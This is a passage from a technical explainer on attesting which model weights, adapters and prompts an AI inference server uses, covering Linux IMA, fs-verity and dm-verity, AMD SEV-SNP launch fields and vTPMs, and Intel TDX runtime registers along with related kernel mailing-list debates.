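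A verifier should therefore check whether every prompt in the log is acceptable, and distrust the machine until its next restart if any isn't. This check doesn't show a customer which of two acceptable versions produced an answer, for example when a server switches between two approved adapters. Someone who builds their own kernel can turn off the table of hashes, but this makes the log longer.

IMA also has to handle files that one program writes while another reads them. The kernel recognises two cases, both of which the documentation calls violations:

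- In an "open writers" violation, a program opens a file for reading while another program has it open for writing. The writer may change the file while IMA is hashing it. This could happen if the inference server starts before a weight download has finished.
- In a "time of measure, time of use" violation, a program opens a file for writing while another program is still reading it. The digest was correct when IMA computed it, but the file may now change.

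For either violation, IMA adds an entry with a template hash of all zeros and extends PCR 10 with all ones. A verifier that replays the zeros will get the wrong register value, so it has to recognise the violation and substitute ones. The verifier then decides whether to trust the machine. A strict rule is reasonable for weights, since they should not change while a server is using them. The operator can avoid accidental violations by finishing the download and remounting the filesystem as read-only before starting the server.

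### Replaying a log that keeps growing

A boot log may have about 50 entries and stops growing once the system is running. An IMA log has 10,000 to 100,000 entries, according to the IMA documentation, and new ones can arrive while the TPM is signing a quote. The quote and the log that a verifier receives may therefore not cover the same entries.

IMA appends each entry to the log before it extends the register, and completes both steps before starting the next entry. If the attestation software gets the quote before reading the log, this order prevents the worst outcome, a log that lacks an entry the quote covers. The log may still contain later entries that the quote doesn't cover.

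For each log entry, the verifier extends its simulated PCR 10 with the hash of the template data, or with all ones if the entry records a violation. It then compares the result with the quote and stops at the first match. If it reaches the end of the log without a match, the log is false or incomplete.

Suppose the agent server's log has 6,003 entries and the quote matches after entry 6,000. The last three entries are still unconfirmed, which is not an error. If entry 6,002 is a new adapter, the verifier has to wait for the next quote before relying on it.

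The verifier can't look up the expected value of PCR 10 in advance, because programs open files in a slightly different order at each boot. But it doesn't have to replay the whole log at every check. IMA only adds entries until the machine restarts, so the verifier can save the value it reached after entry 6,000 and ask for entries from 6,001 onwards next time. Keylime, an open-source system that checks machines repeatedly and compares their IMA entries with a list of approved digests, works this way. Intel Trust Authority can also evaluate an IMA log that arrives with a TPM quote.

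Linux can start a new kernel directly from the old one using kexec, which saves time on large servers but complicates the procedure. The TPM doesn't reset its registers during this kind of restart, so PCR 10 still includes the measurements from before the restart, and the verifier needs the old log as well as the new one. Linux can carry the old log across, but according to the IMA documentation, entries added between loading the new kernel and starting it can be lost, in which case replay fails.

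### Data that does not arrive in a file

IMA measures files, but much of what shapes an AI system's behaviour is never a local file. A user's prompt arrives over the network and goes straight into the inference server's memory, as do system prompts that the agent software fetches from a database and weights that a loader streams from cloud storage. IMA logs no entry for any of these, however broad its policy.

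The operator can have IMA measure system prompts by making the agent software save each new prompt as a file on the measured filesystem and read it back before using it. The verifier then has to trust that the software uses the text it read, and can check this only by examining the measured program. Doing the same for every user request would produce a very large log and store private messages on disk.

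Bohling and colleagues mention text that a program receives through standard input and small programs that users load into the kernel through eBPF as two other known gaps. IMA's threat model also excludes changes to memory after a program has read a file. If a bug lets an attacker alter weights that the server has already loaded, PCR 10 stays the same.

Fast loaders can create another gap by using direct I/O, which reads data from the disk without going through the kernel's file cache. According to the IMA documentation, a policy rule with the option `permit_directio` exempts files opened this way. The documentation recommends the option for databases, but an operator who copies such a rule for model files may leave the weights unmeasured. It is worth testing that each weight file produces an entry with a proper digest.

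### Disks controlled by the host, and fs-verity

IMA hashes a file once, but the kernel may later reread parts of it from the disk if it has removed them from memory to free space. Bohling and colleagues showed that whoever controls the disk can supply different data on the second read. The program then uses that data, while the log still contains the digest of the approved file.

They acknowledge that IMA's original threat model did not cover malicious disks, and they expect the problem mostly on small embedded devices, where memory is scarce. An AI server in a confidential VM is also exposed, because its weight files can be almost as large as its memory, or larger, and the host that supplies the virtual disk is the adversary.

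The remedy is to check data each time the system reads it from the disk. Authenticated disk encryption does this if the host doesn't have the key, and dm-verity does it for a whole read-only disk. For individual files, Linux has fs-verity, which divides a file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and builds a tree of hashes over them.

A 4 GiB weight file has 1,048,576 blocks. Each block's SHA-256 digest takes up 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit into one block and the full set fills 8,192. The digests of those 8,192 blocks fill 64 blocks, whose own digests fit into one. The fs-verity digest is a hash of the root of this tree and some information about the file. When the server reads a block of the weights, the kernel checks it against the tree, using at most three blocks of hashes. If the host has altered the data, the check fails.

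An extended version of the third rule tells IMA to record this digest:

```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f1c2a90-5b7e-4d21-9c64-0a8be7d5f210 digest_type=verity template=ima-ngv2
```

For very large files, this also removes most of the wait at start-up. IMA no longer has to read 20 gigabytes before the server can open the file, because the tree already exists and the kernel checks each block when the server reads it. Someone has to build the tree once, and the file is read-only after that, which suits weights.

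The recorded digest differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest that a model's publisher might list, so the verifier has to compute the fs-verity digest from its own copy with the same settings. If the operator forgets to enable fs-verity for one of the eight files, IMA records zeros for it.

Bohling and colleagues objected in 2020 that fs-verity and dm-verity don't use a TPM, which makes their evidence much weaker for a remote verifier. The `digest_type=verity` rule addresses this for fs-verity. IMA puts the digest into PCR 10, and fs-verity makes sure that later reads match it.

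### Trimming the log, 2023 to 2026

The IMA log stays in kernel memory until the machine restarts. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* estimates up to 300 bytes per entry, so 100,000 entries take up to 30 megabytes. Most AI servers can easily hold that much, but a policy that measures frequently changing files can produce millions of entries, and some smaller machines have little memory to spare.

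If old entries are deleted, a verifier that has only the remaining ones can't replay the log from zero. Microsoft engineers proposed log snapshots in 2023, and the discussion lasted until 2026. Under one proposal from November 2025, the kernel would have deleted the entries up to a chosen point and saved the register values there. The next replay would have started from those values.

Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, objected that the saved values could "whitewash" the log. If the deleted entries included a violation, a verifier that started from the saved values might never detect it. Roberto Sassu, a Huawei engineer, raised a related concern in an exchange with Steven Chen of Microsoft, saying that if the kernel kept a starting value, users might assume they could rely on it.

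Chen (2025), in *Trim N entries of IMA event logs*, proposed a simpler method in which software specifies how many entries the kernel should delete from the beginning of the log. Sassu preferred to move the list aside and then delete it. Zohar (2025), in *IMA event log trimming*, identified the main difference as how long the kernel is unable to add new entries. This delay matters because a program that opens a measured file has to wait for its entry to be added. Moving the whole list takes only a moment, because the kernel switches to an empty one.

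The final version supports both methods. Sassu's kernel documentation, *doc* (2026), describes them as follows:

- Attestation software can ask the kernel to set the entire current log aside, save a copy, and then confirm the deletion.
- It can instead read the log, replay it until the registers match the quote, and delete exactly that number of entries. The unconfirmed ones stay in the kernel for the next quote.

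Zohar's merge request, *integrity* (2026), put the feature behind a build option that is off by default, `CONFIG_IMA_STAGING`, because deleting entries breaks attestation unless someone has saved them. The feature shipped in Linux 7.2 on 16 August 2026, according to Linux Journal's *Linux Kernel 7.2 Officially Released with Cache-Aware Scheduling* (2026).

An operator can't hide an unapproved model by trimming the log, because PCR 10 still includes the deleted entry and replaying the shortened log won't reproduce the register's value. Trimming can still accidentally lose entries that a verifier needs. A verifier that has followed the machine since boot can continue from its own saved value, but a new customer's verifier needs every entry from the beginning. Sassu therefore advises keeping the complete log in storage even after one verifier has checked it.

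### IMA without a TPM on Intel TDX

IMA was designed around the TPM, which is a problem in confidential VMs. If IMA could extend one of the runtime registers of an Intel TDX guest, the processor's own quote would cover the files the guest opens, and the customer wouldn't have to trust a vTPM that the cloud company runs.

Intel built a prototype, which it describes in *Runtime Integrity Measurement and Attestation in a Trust Domain*. A modified kernel keeps the usual IMA log but extends a TDX register where standard Linux would extend PCR 10. The verifier replays the log and compares the result with the register value in the TDX quote.

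Gong, a Huawei engineer, proposed in *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* (June 2025) that standard Linux separate IMA from the TPM code and define a common interface for any device that can hold IMA's measurements. Such a device would have to start up, extend a register and supply a boot aggregate. The four patches contained this interface and a version of the TPM code that used it. Drivers for TDX and for VirtCCA, Huawei's own confidential computing technology, could be added later.

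Bottomley (2025) and Zohar (2025) objected to the proposal in the thread *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework*. Bottomley replied that Linux already had a common layer for attestation in confidential VMs, called TSM, and that Gong was building a second one. Bottomley thought IMA should use TSM, which could in theory support TPMs too. Zohar insisted that existing security guarantees should persist, for example by keeping the TPM as the default, and asked whether IMA would ever need to extend several devices at once.

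That question matters for a guest with both a vTPM and TDX registers. If IMA extended only one of them, a verifier that checked only the other would find no file measurements.

Neither objection rules out the idea, and Bottomley's suggests a way to do it, but the work seems to have stalled in standard Linux. By February 2026, Gong's thread had only those two replies and no revised version. The IMA changes from late April to early August 2026, including Bravi's, contain no TDX driver. Huawei's openEuler distribution merged a related set of patches, Gong's *IMA RoT*, which supports VirtCCA but has no TDX driver. An operator who wants IMA in a TDX guest therefore has to maintain a modified kernel or use a vTPM.

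## AMD SEV-SNP and commitments made at launch, from 2020

On an AMD processor, IMA has no hardware register to extend. AMD published a white paper on SEV-SNP in January 2020, and EPYC 7003 server chips were the first to support the technology, according to AMD's overview of its SEV features. A guest's launch digest and HOST_DATA stay the same while it runs.

An operator who wants the report to cover an AI model must therefore commit to the model before the guest starts. In practice, the operator commits to a hash of the weights and relies on software inside the guest to enforce it. The hash can go on the kernel command line, which the launch digest covers, or in HOST_DATA, which the host fills in.

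### Hashing the initial memory page by page

The AMD Secure Processor is an Arm core with its own firmware, on the same chip as the main cores. The hypervisor launches a guest by sending it three commands, which AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) defines:

1. SNP_LAUNCH_START sets the launch digest to zero and stores the guest's policy, a set of switches such as whether the host may debug the guest.
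2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE adds memory to the guest. The secure processor hashes each 4-kilobyte page into the digest and encrypts the page.
3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH closes the digest and allows the guest to run.

Once the guest is running, the secure processor rejects any further SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE for it, so nobody can add to the digest. Each page changes the digest by this rule:

DIGEST_NEW = SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

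PAGE_INFO is a 112-byte structure with the following parts:

| Part | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| DIGEST_CUR | 48 bytes | The launch digest so far |
| CONTENTS | 48 bytes | The SHA-384 digest of the page, or zeros for some types of page |
| LENGTH | 2 bytes | The length of the structure |
| PAGE_TYPE | 1 byte | The type of page |
| IMI_PAGE | 1 byte | Whether the page belongs to a helper program for migration |
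| VMPL permissions | 4 bytes | What the guest's less privileged software may do with the page |
| GPA | 8 bytes | The page's address in the guest's memory |

The rule resembles extending a TPM register, because each new digest depends on the previous one. The secure processor also mixes in the page's address, type and permissions. Loading the same code at a different address, or the same pages in a different order, gives a different launch digest. The host can add memory in 2-megabyte pages, but the secure processor still hashes them in 4-kilobyte pieces, so the page size doesn't affect the digest.

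A 4 MiB firmware image takes 1,024 rounds. If the agent server's eight weight files total 160 gigabytes, they would take about 39 million rounds, which is one good reason to keep them on disk.

The secure processor doesn't hash the contents of every page. It does hash normal pages and the pages that hold each virtual processor's starting state. For three other types, it records the address, type and permissions but puts zeros in CONTENTS:

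- The secrets page holds random keys that the guest uses to communicate with the secure processor. Hashing them would change the digest at every launch.
- The CPUID page holds the host's description of the processor's features. The secure processor checks many of these values for safety instead of hashing them.
- Pages of the type "unmeasured" can hold anything.

If the host delivered the system prompt in an unmeasured page, the launch digest would be the same for every prompt. Guest software should therefore treat such a page as untrusted input. Auditors of WhatsApp's confidential VMs later looked for inputs that the measurements did not cover.

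### Computing the expected digest

A verifier needs to know an approved guest's launch digest in advance. Asad and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the digest covers the guest's firmware, Linux kernel, initial file system used during boot, kernel command line and the starting state of its virtual processors. QEMU, which runs virtual machines on many Linux hosts, can cover the kernel files indirectly, through their hashes. Its documentation for AMD's older SEV technology shows a digest computed over the firmware and a block of these hashes.

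A tool called sev-snp-measure computes the expected value from these files and the number of virtual processors. Each virtual processor has its own page of starting state, so moving the agent server from 8 virtual processors to 16 changes the digest even if every file stays the same. The verifier also needs exactly the same files as the operator, so a timestamp that the compiler writes into the kernel is enough to cause a mismatch.

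The policy is separate from the launch digest, and a verifier has to check it too. If the policy allows debugging, the host can ask the secure processor to decrypt the guest's memory, so even a correct launch digest gives little assurance.

All of this depends on the secrecy of the key that signs the report. Asad and colleagues describe an attack on first-generation SEV-SNP chips that used software alone to extract the secret from which the signing key is derived. An attacker with that secret can sign a report with any launch digest and any firmware version. AMD patched the vulnerability that gave the researchers access, but a customer with valuable data has good reason to accept only later generations of chip.

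### HOST_DATA and the signed ID block

With SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the hypervisor can supply two more items, HOST_DATA and the ID block.

HOST_DATA is 32 bytes long, exactly the size of a SHA-256 digest and too short for a SHA-384 digest. The secure processor copies it into every report without interpreting it and mixes it into every secret key it derives for the guest. If a guest encrypts its stored files with such a key, it can't open them after the host relaunches it with a different HOST_DATA value.

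The ID block lets the guest's owner decide in advance which guest may start. Its 96 bytes consist of:

- the expected launch digest (48 bytes)
- a family ID and an image ID, which the owner chooses freely (16 bytes each)
- the version of the block's format (4 bytes)
- the guest's security version number (4 bytes)
- the expected policy (8 bytes)

The owner signs the block and gives it to the host. At the end of the launch, the secure processor compares the expected digest and policy with the actual ones and checks the signature. If either value doesn't match or the signature is invalid, the launch fails. Asad and colleagues point out that without an ID block, a modified guest would already have run by the time a verifier noticed the wrong digest in its report.

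The report also contains a SHA-384 digest of the owner's public key. A verifier can use it to accept any guest that a particular owner has signed, without keeping a list of launch digests. But the ID block is optional and passes through the host, which can leave it out, so this works only if the verifier checks for the key's digest.

The ID block has no field for HOST_DATA, so a host can combine an image that the owner has signed with any HOST_DATA value. An owner who also wants to sign the choice of model could split a SHA-256 digest between the family ID and the image ID, since both appear in the report. The owner would then have to sign a new block for every new model.

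| Report field | Size | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | 48 bytes | The secure processor, from the initial memory |
| HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | The host, at launch |
| FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID | 16 bytes each | The owner, in the ID block |
| ID_KEY_DIGEST | 48 bytes | The secure processor, from the owner's public key |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | Guest software, at each request |

A guest keeps its launch digest and HOST_DATA when the host migrates it to another machine through a migration agent, which is a separate confidential VM. The agent handles the guest's exported record, which contains both values, so under AMD's specification the customer has to trust the agent. A verifier should check the agent's own report or require a policy that forbids migration agents.

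### The root hash of a disk on the command line

A launch digest can cover 160 gigabytes of weights through a single 32-byte hash. The operator puts the eight files on a read-only disk image and builds a dm-verity tree over it. The tree works like the fs-verity tree for a single file, but covers every block of the image, including file names and directories.

With blocks of 4,096 bytes and SHA-256, the tree for the agent server's disk has these levels:

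| Level | Number of blocks |
|---|---|
| Data on the disk | 39,062,500 |
| Digests of the data blocks | 305,176 |
| Digests of the level above | 2,385 |
| Digests of the level above | 19 |
| Top block | 1 |

The hash tree takes up about 1.26 gigabytes, and the root hash is the hash of its top block. The operator puts the root hash on the kernel command line. During boot, a program in the initial file system reads it and has the kernel open the disk under dm-verity. The launch digest covers both that program and the command line, so a host that changes the root hash also changes the digest.

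If the host alters one block of the fifth weight file, the guest can still boot, and the inference server's read fails only when it reaches that block, as with fs-verity. If the host also alters the hash tree, the kernel finds the mismatch higher in the tree, at the latest when it compares the top block with the root hash.

Unlike with IMA, the verifier needs no event log, and the order in which the server opens the files doesn't matter. But the verifier has to reproduce the disk image exactly. The same eight files give a different root hash if the file system has different timestamps or the operator chose a different salt (an extra value that dm-verity adds to each hash).

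### Tinfoil's configuration file

Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, adds one step to this chain. Its kernel command line contains the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file, and that file contains the dm-verity root hash of the weights. The file also lists the version of the VM image, the resources the guest needs, and the container images, which package the inference server and other programs.

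During boot, the guest compares the configuration file on its disk with the digest on the command line. It then opens the weight disk under dm-verity and starts the inference server as the file specifies. On machines with NVIDIA graphics processors, it also checks each processor's attestation and stops if the check fails.

Tinfoil publishes the configuration file on GitHub. For each release, an automated process on GitHub computes the expected measurements, signs them and adds them to Sigstore, a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. A customer's software compares the running server's report with these measurements before sending any prompts. Tinfoil can still release a server with different weights, but the new measurements will be in the public log.

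Tinfoil's main service puts a router between the customer and the model. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies each model server. A list inside the router determines which GitHub repository may supply each model, and changing that list changes the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release from each repository, so if Tinfoil publishes new weights under the same repository, a customer who checks only the router will see no change in the measurement. The router also serves a list of each model's current release and expected measurement, which a customer who cares about exact versions should save.

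Tinfoil also lets customers attach encrypted disks that the guest can write to. The attestation doesn't cover their contents, and the host can restore an older copy of a disk. If an adapter were stored on such a disk, the launch commitment wouldn't cover it, and the host could make the server use an older version.

### A policy hash in HOST_DATA

If the commitment is on the command line, the launch digest changes with every new model. An operator with one guest image and many customers may prefer to keep the digest constant and put the part that varies in HOST_DATA.

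Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs groups of containers in their own virtual machines, does this with a policy. Software on the host tells an agent inside the guest which containers to start. In a confidential VM the host could abuse this channel, for example by asking for a different inference server. The policy lists the requests that the agent may accept, and Kata writes its hash into HOST_DATA. (This container policy is unrelated to SEV-SNP's 8-byte guest policy.)

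Contrast, Edgeless Systems' confidential container system, builds on Kata. According to the company's *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*, the launch digest covers the kernel, initial file system and command line, and HOST_DATA identifies the container policy. The report data holds a digest of the verifier's nonce and the guest's public key for encrypted connections.

Contrast also uses the ID block, but with an unusual signature. It starts from a fixed signature, the pair of numbers (2, 1), and calculates a public key for which this signature on the block is valid. Nobody knows the matching private key, so nobody can sign a different block with it. Customers therefore don't have to trust the company to protect a signing key, as they would if it signed the block with its own. The public key's digest in the report identifies one combination of launch digest and guest policy, rather than a person or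 company.

An AI operator can use HOST_DATA in the same way for a manifest. For the agent server, the manifest would list the digests of the eight weight files, the tokenizer, the adapter, the system prompt and the tool configuration. The host puts the manifest's SHA-256 digest in HOST_DATA and supplies the manifest itself on a virtual disk.

### Making HOST_DATA binding

The secure processor never sees the manifest, so a host can put one manifest's hash in HOST_DATA and give the guest another. To prevent this, the guest software has to do the following before it loads any of the listed files:

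1. It copies the manifest into protected memory, so that the host can't change it between the check and its use.
2. It requests its own attestation report and reads HOST_DATA from it. The request and the reply are encrypted with a key that only the guest and the secure processor have, so the host can't substitute another value.
3. It hashes its copy of the manifest and stops if the result differs from HOST_DATA.
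4. It checks each file against the manifest as it loads it.

The verifier checks the launch digest to see whether the guest runs software that follows these steps, and checks HOST_DATA to see which manifest the host chose.

Suppose manifest A lists the current adapter and manifest B lists last month's. The verifier expects A, and the guest image is one that the verifier has approved:

| Hash in HOST_DATA | Manifest on the disk | Does the guest compare them? | Result |
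|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | The server loads the current adapter, and the verifier accepts the report |
| A | B | No | The server loads the old adapter, and the verifier accepts the report |
| A | B | Yes | The guest stops before loading the adapter |
| B | B | Yes | The server loads the old adapter, and the verifier rejects the report if it checks HOST_DATA |

In the second row, the customer gets the wrong model even though every signature is valid and every field has its expected value. The hardware doesn't perform the comparison, so a customer who relies on HOST_DATA should check that the guest's source code does.

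A host might also try to answer a verifier on behalf of a guest that has stopped. AMD's firmware lets the host request a signed report about a guest, and that report contains the correct launch digest and HOST_DATA. But the secure processor fills its report data field with zeros, so a verifier that checks for its nonce will reject the report.

The command-line design also relies on a program in the guest to read the root hash and use it. Its advantage is that the launch digest covers both the software and the model, so a verifier has to compare only one value, whereas with HOST_DATA a careless verifier can check the software but not the model.

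### Models and adapters chosen later

Suppose the agent server starts on Monday and the operator tries to load a new adapter on Wednesday. Reports from Tuesday and Thursday will have the same launch digest and HOST_DATA. If the guest software strictly enforces the manifest, it will reject the new adapter. If it doesn't, Thursday's report will not show the change.

The operator has several ways to handle this, each with a cost:

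- Restarting the guest with a new manifest gives precise evidence, but interrupts the service while the server reloads its weights.
- Listing several adapters in the manifest lets the server switch among them. The report then shows which adapters the server may use but not which one produced an answer.
- Listing a public key in the manifest lets the guest accept any adapter signed with the matching private key. The report then shows who can approve adapters, and the customer has to trust that signer.
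- Putting the current adapter's digest in the report data identifies it at the moment of the report, but leaves no record of earlier ones.

A service that lets each user choose from thousands of adapters can realistically use only the last two. None of the four gives the verifier a tamper-proof history of what the server loaded. Such a history requires a register that guest software can extend.

AMD still doesn't appear to offer a hardware register that a running guest can extend. Ortiz (2024) proposed *tsm*, a Linux interface for such registers, and named Intel TDX, Arm CCA and RISC-V CoVE as designs that have them. Version 1.57 of AMD's specification lists the messages that a running guest can send to the secure processor. They cover reports, keys, processor features, migration and the clock, and none extends a register.

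The newest version on AMD's overview page is 1.58, from May 2025, and a Linux *crypto/ccp* patch that Andersen reviewed in June 2026 still refers to it. The report format that Asad and colleagues described the same month adds fields showing which security fixes were active, but it has no runtime register. AMD's list of new features for each generation, up to EPYC 9006, doesn't include one.

### A virtual TPM inside the guest

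The usual substitute is a vTPM that runs inside the guest's protected memory, where the hypervisor cannot access it. It must also be isolated from the guest's own kernel, or a compromised kernel could rewrite the registers.

SEV-SNP makes this possible by dividing the guest's software into four privilege levels, from VMPL0, the highest, to VMPL3. A small program called an SVSM (Secure VM Service Module) runs at VMPL0, while the operating system runs at a lower level, such as VMPL2. The processor prevents the operating system from reading or changing the SVSM's memory. The operating system can send TPM commands to the SVSM, including commands to extend a PCR.

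A verifier then has to connect the vTPM's signature to AMD's. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) specifies how. The SVSM writes a manifest that contains the vTPM's public key (this manifest describes services, not model files). It requests a report from the secure processor with

REPORT_DATA = SHA-512(nonce || manifest)

which fills the 64-byte field exactly. The verifier proceeds as follows:

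1. It checks AMD's signature on the report and compares the launch digest, which covers the SVSM, with the expected value.
2. It checks that the report came from VMPL0. The SVSM erases the operating system's copy of the VMPL0 communication key early on, so a compromised kernel can't obtain such a report for a fake vTPM.
3. It hashes its nonce and the manifest, and compares the result with the report data.
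4. It checks that the TPM quote comes from the vTPM whose key is in the manifest.
5. It replays the event log against the PCRs in the quote.

In the fourth step, the verifier used to need an additional exchange to confirm that the signing key belonged to the vTPM identified in the manifest. The original manifest contains only the vTPM's endorsement key, which identifies a TPM but normally doesn't sign quotes. The March 2026 version of the specification adds a manifest format that can include signing keys.

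With this arrangement, the agent server can record Wednesday's adapter. IMA or the server's own loader extends a PCR with the adapter's digest, and Thursday's quote covers that PCR. *Updates on Coconut SVSM*, a FOSDEM slide deck about an open-source SVSM, lists measured boot and IMA as uses of the SVSM's PCRs.

These PCRs are only as reliable as the SVSM's code, but the customer can identify that code from the launch digest.

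*SVSM vTPM* (Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli, 2024) describes a vTPM that creates new random secrets at every boot and saves nothing. The verifier therefore has to obtain the vTPM's new key after every restart, and the operator can't use the vTPM to keep a disk key between boots. The record of loaded models is unaffected, because PCRs reset at each boot anyway. *COCONUT SVSM* (KVM Forum, 2025) announces a talk on progress towards a vTPM that keeps its state.

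### Launch fields on Intel TDX

Intel TDX has three fields that serve the same purpose as HOST_DATA, in addition to its runtime registers. The host fills them in when it creates the guest, and they appear in every quote:

| Field | Intended use |
|---|---|
| MRCONFIGID | Configuration of the guest that someone other than its owner defines, such as operating system settings |
| MROWNER | Identity of the guest's owner |
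| MROWNERCONFIG | Configuration that the owner defines, such as settings for a particular workload |

Each of the three fields is 48 bytes long, enough for a full SHA-384 digest, so the operator has 144 bytes in total, compared with 32 on AMD. The fields' intended uses are only conventions. AMD checks the owner's signature on the ID block, but TDX has no equivalent check, so the host can write any value into MROWNER.

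Xing (2024), in *tsm*, calls values like these static registers because they are fixed when the host builds the guest. Xing (2025) made them available to guest software as ordinary files in a later Linux change. The agent server's loader can therefore hash its manifest and compare the result with the file `mrconfigid`, without requesting and decoding a full quote. Unlike `mrtd:sha384`, the file for the launch digest, `mrconfigid` has no hash function in its name, which fits a field where the host can put any bytes.

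As with HOST_DATA, the guest software must compare the field with the manifest it received, and the verifier must compare the field with the manifest it expects.

dstack, an open-source system for running containers in confidential VMs, gives verifiers a choice between a launch field and a log. A verifier can replay a log of events that the guest recorded in a TDX runtime register (RTMR). Since 2026 it can instead check MRCONFIGID. This is much simpler, because the verifier compares one fixed value and doesn't have to parse a log or reconstruct the order of events.

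The simpler check doesn't cover anything that happens after launch. If the agent server loads a second adapter and extends an RTMR with its digest, a verifier that checks only MRCONFIGID will accept later quotes without detecting the adapter. On TDX, the launch digest usually covers the guest's firmware, while the kernel and its command line go into RTMRs. The verifier must still compare those registers with known values to confirm that the guest runs the software that enforces MRCONFIGID.

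## Intel TDX and registers extended at run time, from 2021

A program in an Intel TDX guest can add to the signed measurements after launch. Each guest has four runtime measurement registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, and every quote includes their values. If the agent server loads a new adapter, it can extend one of these registers with the adapter's digest, and later quotes will reflect it. An SEV-SNP guest needs a software TPM to do the same.

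The TDX module, which keeps these registers, is Intel software that runs in a separate processor mode, between the hypervisor and the guests. Intel published a design guide for guest firmware in October 2020 (Intel, 2020) and the module's *Architecture Specification* in April 2021 (Intel, 2021). The hardware came later. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes TDX as new in the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon server processors.

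### What each register contains

A TPM has 24 registers, called PCRs, while a TDX guest has one launch digest, called MRTD, and the four RTMRs, so the UEFI specification, the standard for PC firmware, assigns several PCRs to each TDX register. The table combines that mapping, reproduced in Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib.h* (2025), with the contents that Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists for its own machines.

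| TDX register | Contents | Corresponding PCRs |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Guest firmware | 0 |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration, including hardware tables and Secure Boot settings | 1 and 7 |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader (shim and GRUB) | 2 to 6 |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and its command line | 8 to 15 |
| RTMR3 | Whatever applications choose to record | None |

Once the guest starts, the firmware extends RTMR0 with its configuration and RTMR1 with the boot loader. GRUB measures its commands and the files it reads. On a TPM, these measurements go into PCR 8 and PCR 9, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, so on TDX both go into RTMR2.

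Combining PCRs makes some checks harder. On a TPM machine, PCR 7 stays the same as long as the Secure Boot settings and keys do, so a verifier can compare it with a fixed value. On TDX, RTMR0 covers both those settings and keys and the contents of PCR 1, such as the boot order. If the operator changes the boot order, RTMR0 changes even though the Secure Boot settings and keys haven't. The verifier then has to replay the log and check the Secure Boot entries individually.

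The numbering in the firmware's log can also cause mistakes. The log uses 0 for MRTD, 1 for RTMR0, 2 for RTMR1 and 3 for RTMR2. A verifier that assumes an entry marked 3 belongs to RTMR3 will compute the wrong values for both RTMR2 and RTMR3.

RTMR3 suits AI artifacts because the firmware, boot loader and kernel normally don't extend it. Google Cloud lists only RTMR0 to RTMR2 as registers to check against the firmware's log. An application that uses RTMR3 therefore starts from a known value, typically zero, and can keep a complete log of its own. If the application used RTMR2 instead, the verifier would have to merge the application's log with the boot log.

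RTMR3 is also safer than PCR 23, its nearest TPM equivalent, because Linux offers programs no way to reset an RTMR.

The rule for extending an RTMR is the TPM rule with a fixed hash function:

RTMR_new = SHA-384(RTMR_old || digest)

Both inputs are 48 bytes long, so the module always hashes 96 bytes. A TDX quote contains each register's value, whereas a TPM quote contains one hash of all the selected registers. If replay fails on TDX, the verifier can therefore see which register did not match.

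### The dispute over logging, 2024 to 2025

The TDX module could extend registers for a guest from the start, but standard Linux gave ordinary programs no way to request this. Ortiz (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, proposed an interface for TDX and similar designs from Arm and RISC-V. A program would pass the kernel a digest and a register number, and the kernel would have that register extended. The January 2024 proposal listed event log support as work still to do.

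James Bottomley, a kernel developer who co-wrote *Intel TDX Demystified*, replied to Ortiz that the interface was unusable without a log. He wanted a program to submit a log entry, and the kernel to extend the register and store the entry in a single operation. Otherwise the log and the register could stop matching.

This can happen without any malice. Suppose one program on the agent server records weights and another records prompts, and both use RTMR3:

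1. The weight program extends the register with the weights' digest.
2. The prompt program extends it with the prompt's digest.
3. The prompt program adds its entry to the log.
4. The weight program adds its entry to the log.

The register now records the weights and then the prompt, but the log lists them in reverse order. In the toy register from earlier, where new = (10 × old + m) mod 97, weights with the digest 12 followed by a prompt with the digest 7 give 30. Replaying the log gives 82, so the verifier rejects an honest server.

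Leaving out the log is worse. Bottomley pointed out that even a small virtual machine may start several helper containers, and a verifier with no log has to try every possible order. Eight containers can start in 40,320 orders.

Xing, an Intel engineer, thought programs could solve this themselves if each one locked the log file, wrote its entry, extended the register and released the lock. A malicious program could hold the lock forever or damage the log, but Xing argued that nobody should trust a guest running such a program. Dan Williams, who maintains this part of Linux, sided with Bottomley. In Williams's experience, when the kernel relies on programs to follow a rule, developers almost always wish later that the kernel had enforced it.

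A lock is enough on a server where one operator controls every program that records measurements, as is the case on many AI servers. But it fails if even one program ignores it, which a bug can cause.

In August 2024, Qinkun Bao of Google wrote that the company was about to release a product based on Ortiz's patches, and that RTMR3 was "completely unused" without them. Bao objected to delaying the work for months over a problem that TPMs hadn't solved either.

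In September 2024, Xing (2024), in *[PATCH RFC 0/3] tsm*, tried a version in which the kernel kept a log for each register, but the developers disagreed about its format. Bottomley asked why Intel didn't make its signing software produce TPM-style quotes for RTMR values, so that existing tools would work. Xing answered that a TPM quote can't hold all the evidence a verifier needs. On a TPM machine, the verifier trusts the first firmware code to run, while on TDX it checks a measurement of the guest's initial memory. TDX also depends on the TDX module, its loader and the processor's microcode, some of which the host can update while guests are running. A verifier would therefore need a second statement about these components before it could trust the TPM-style quote.

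By February 2025, the proposed interface no longer included a log. Xing, in *[PATCH v2 0/4] tsm*, offered only ways to read and extend registers, and explained in March that no single log format seemed to suit every application. Bottomley replied that different programs could use different formats, and that programs that distrust each other need separate registers and logs anyway. Bottomley also repeated that it is hard to keep a log consistent with a register from outside the kernel. Linux nevertheless adopted the interface without a log in version 6.16 (Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.16'* (2025)).

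### The files in Linux 6.16

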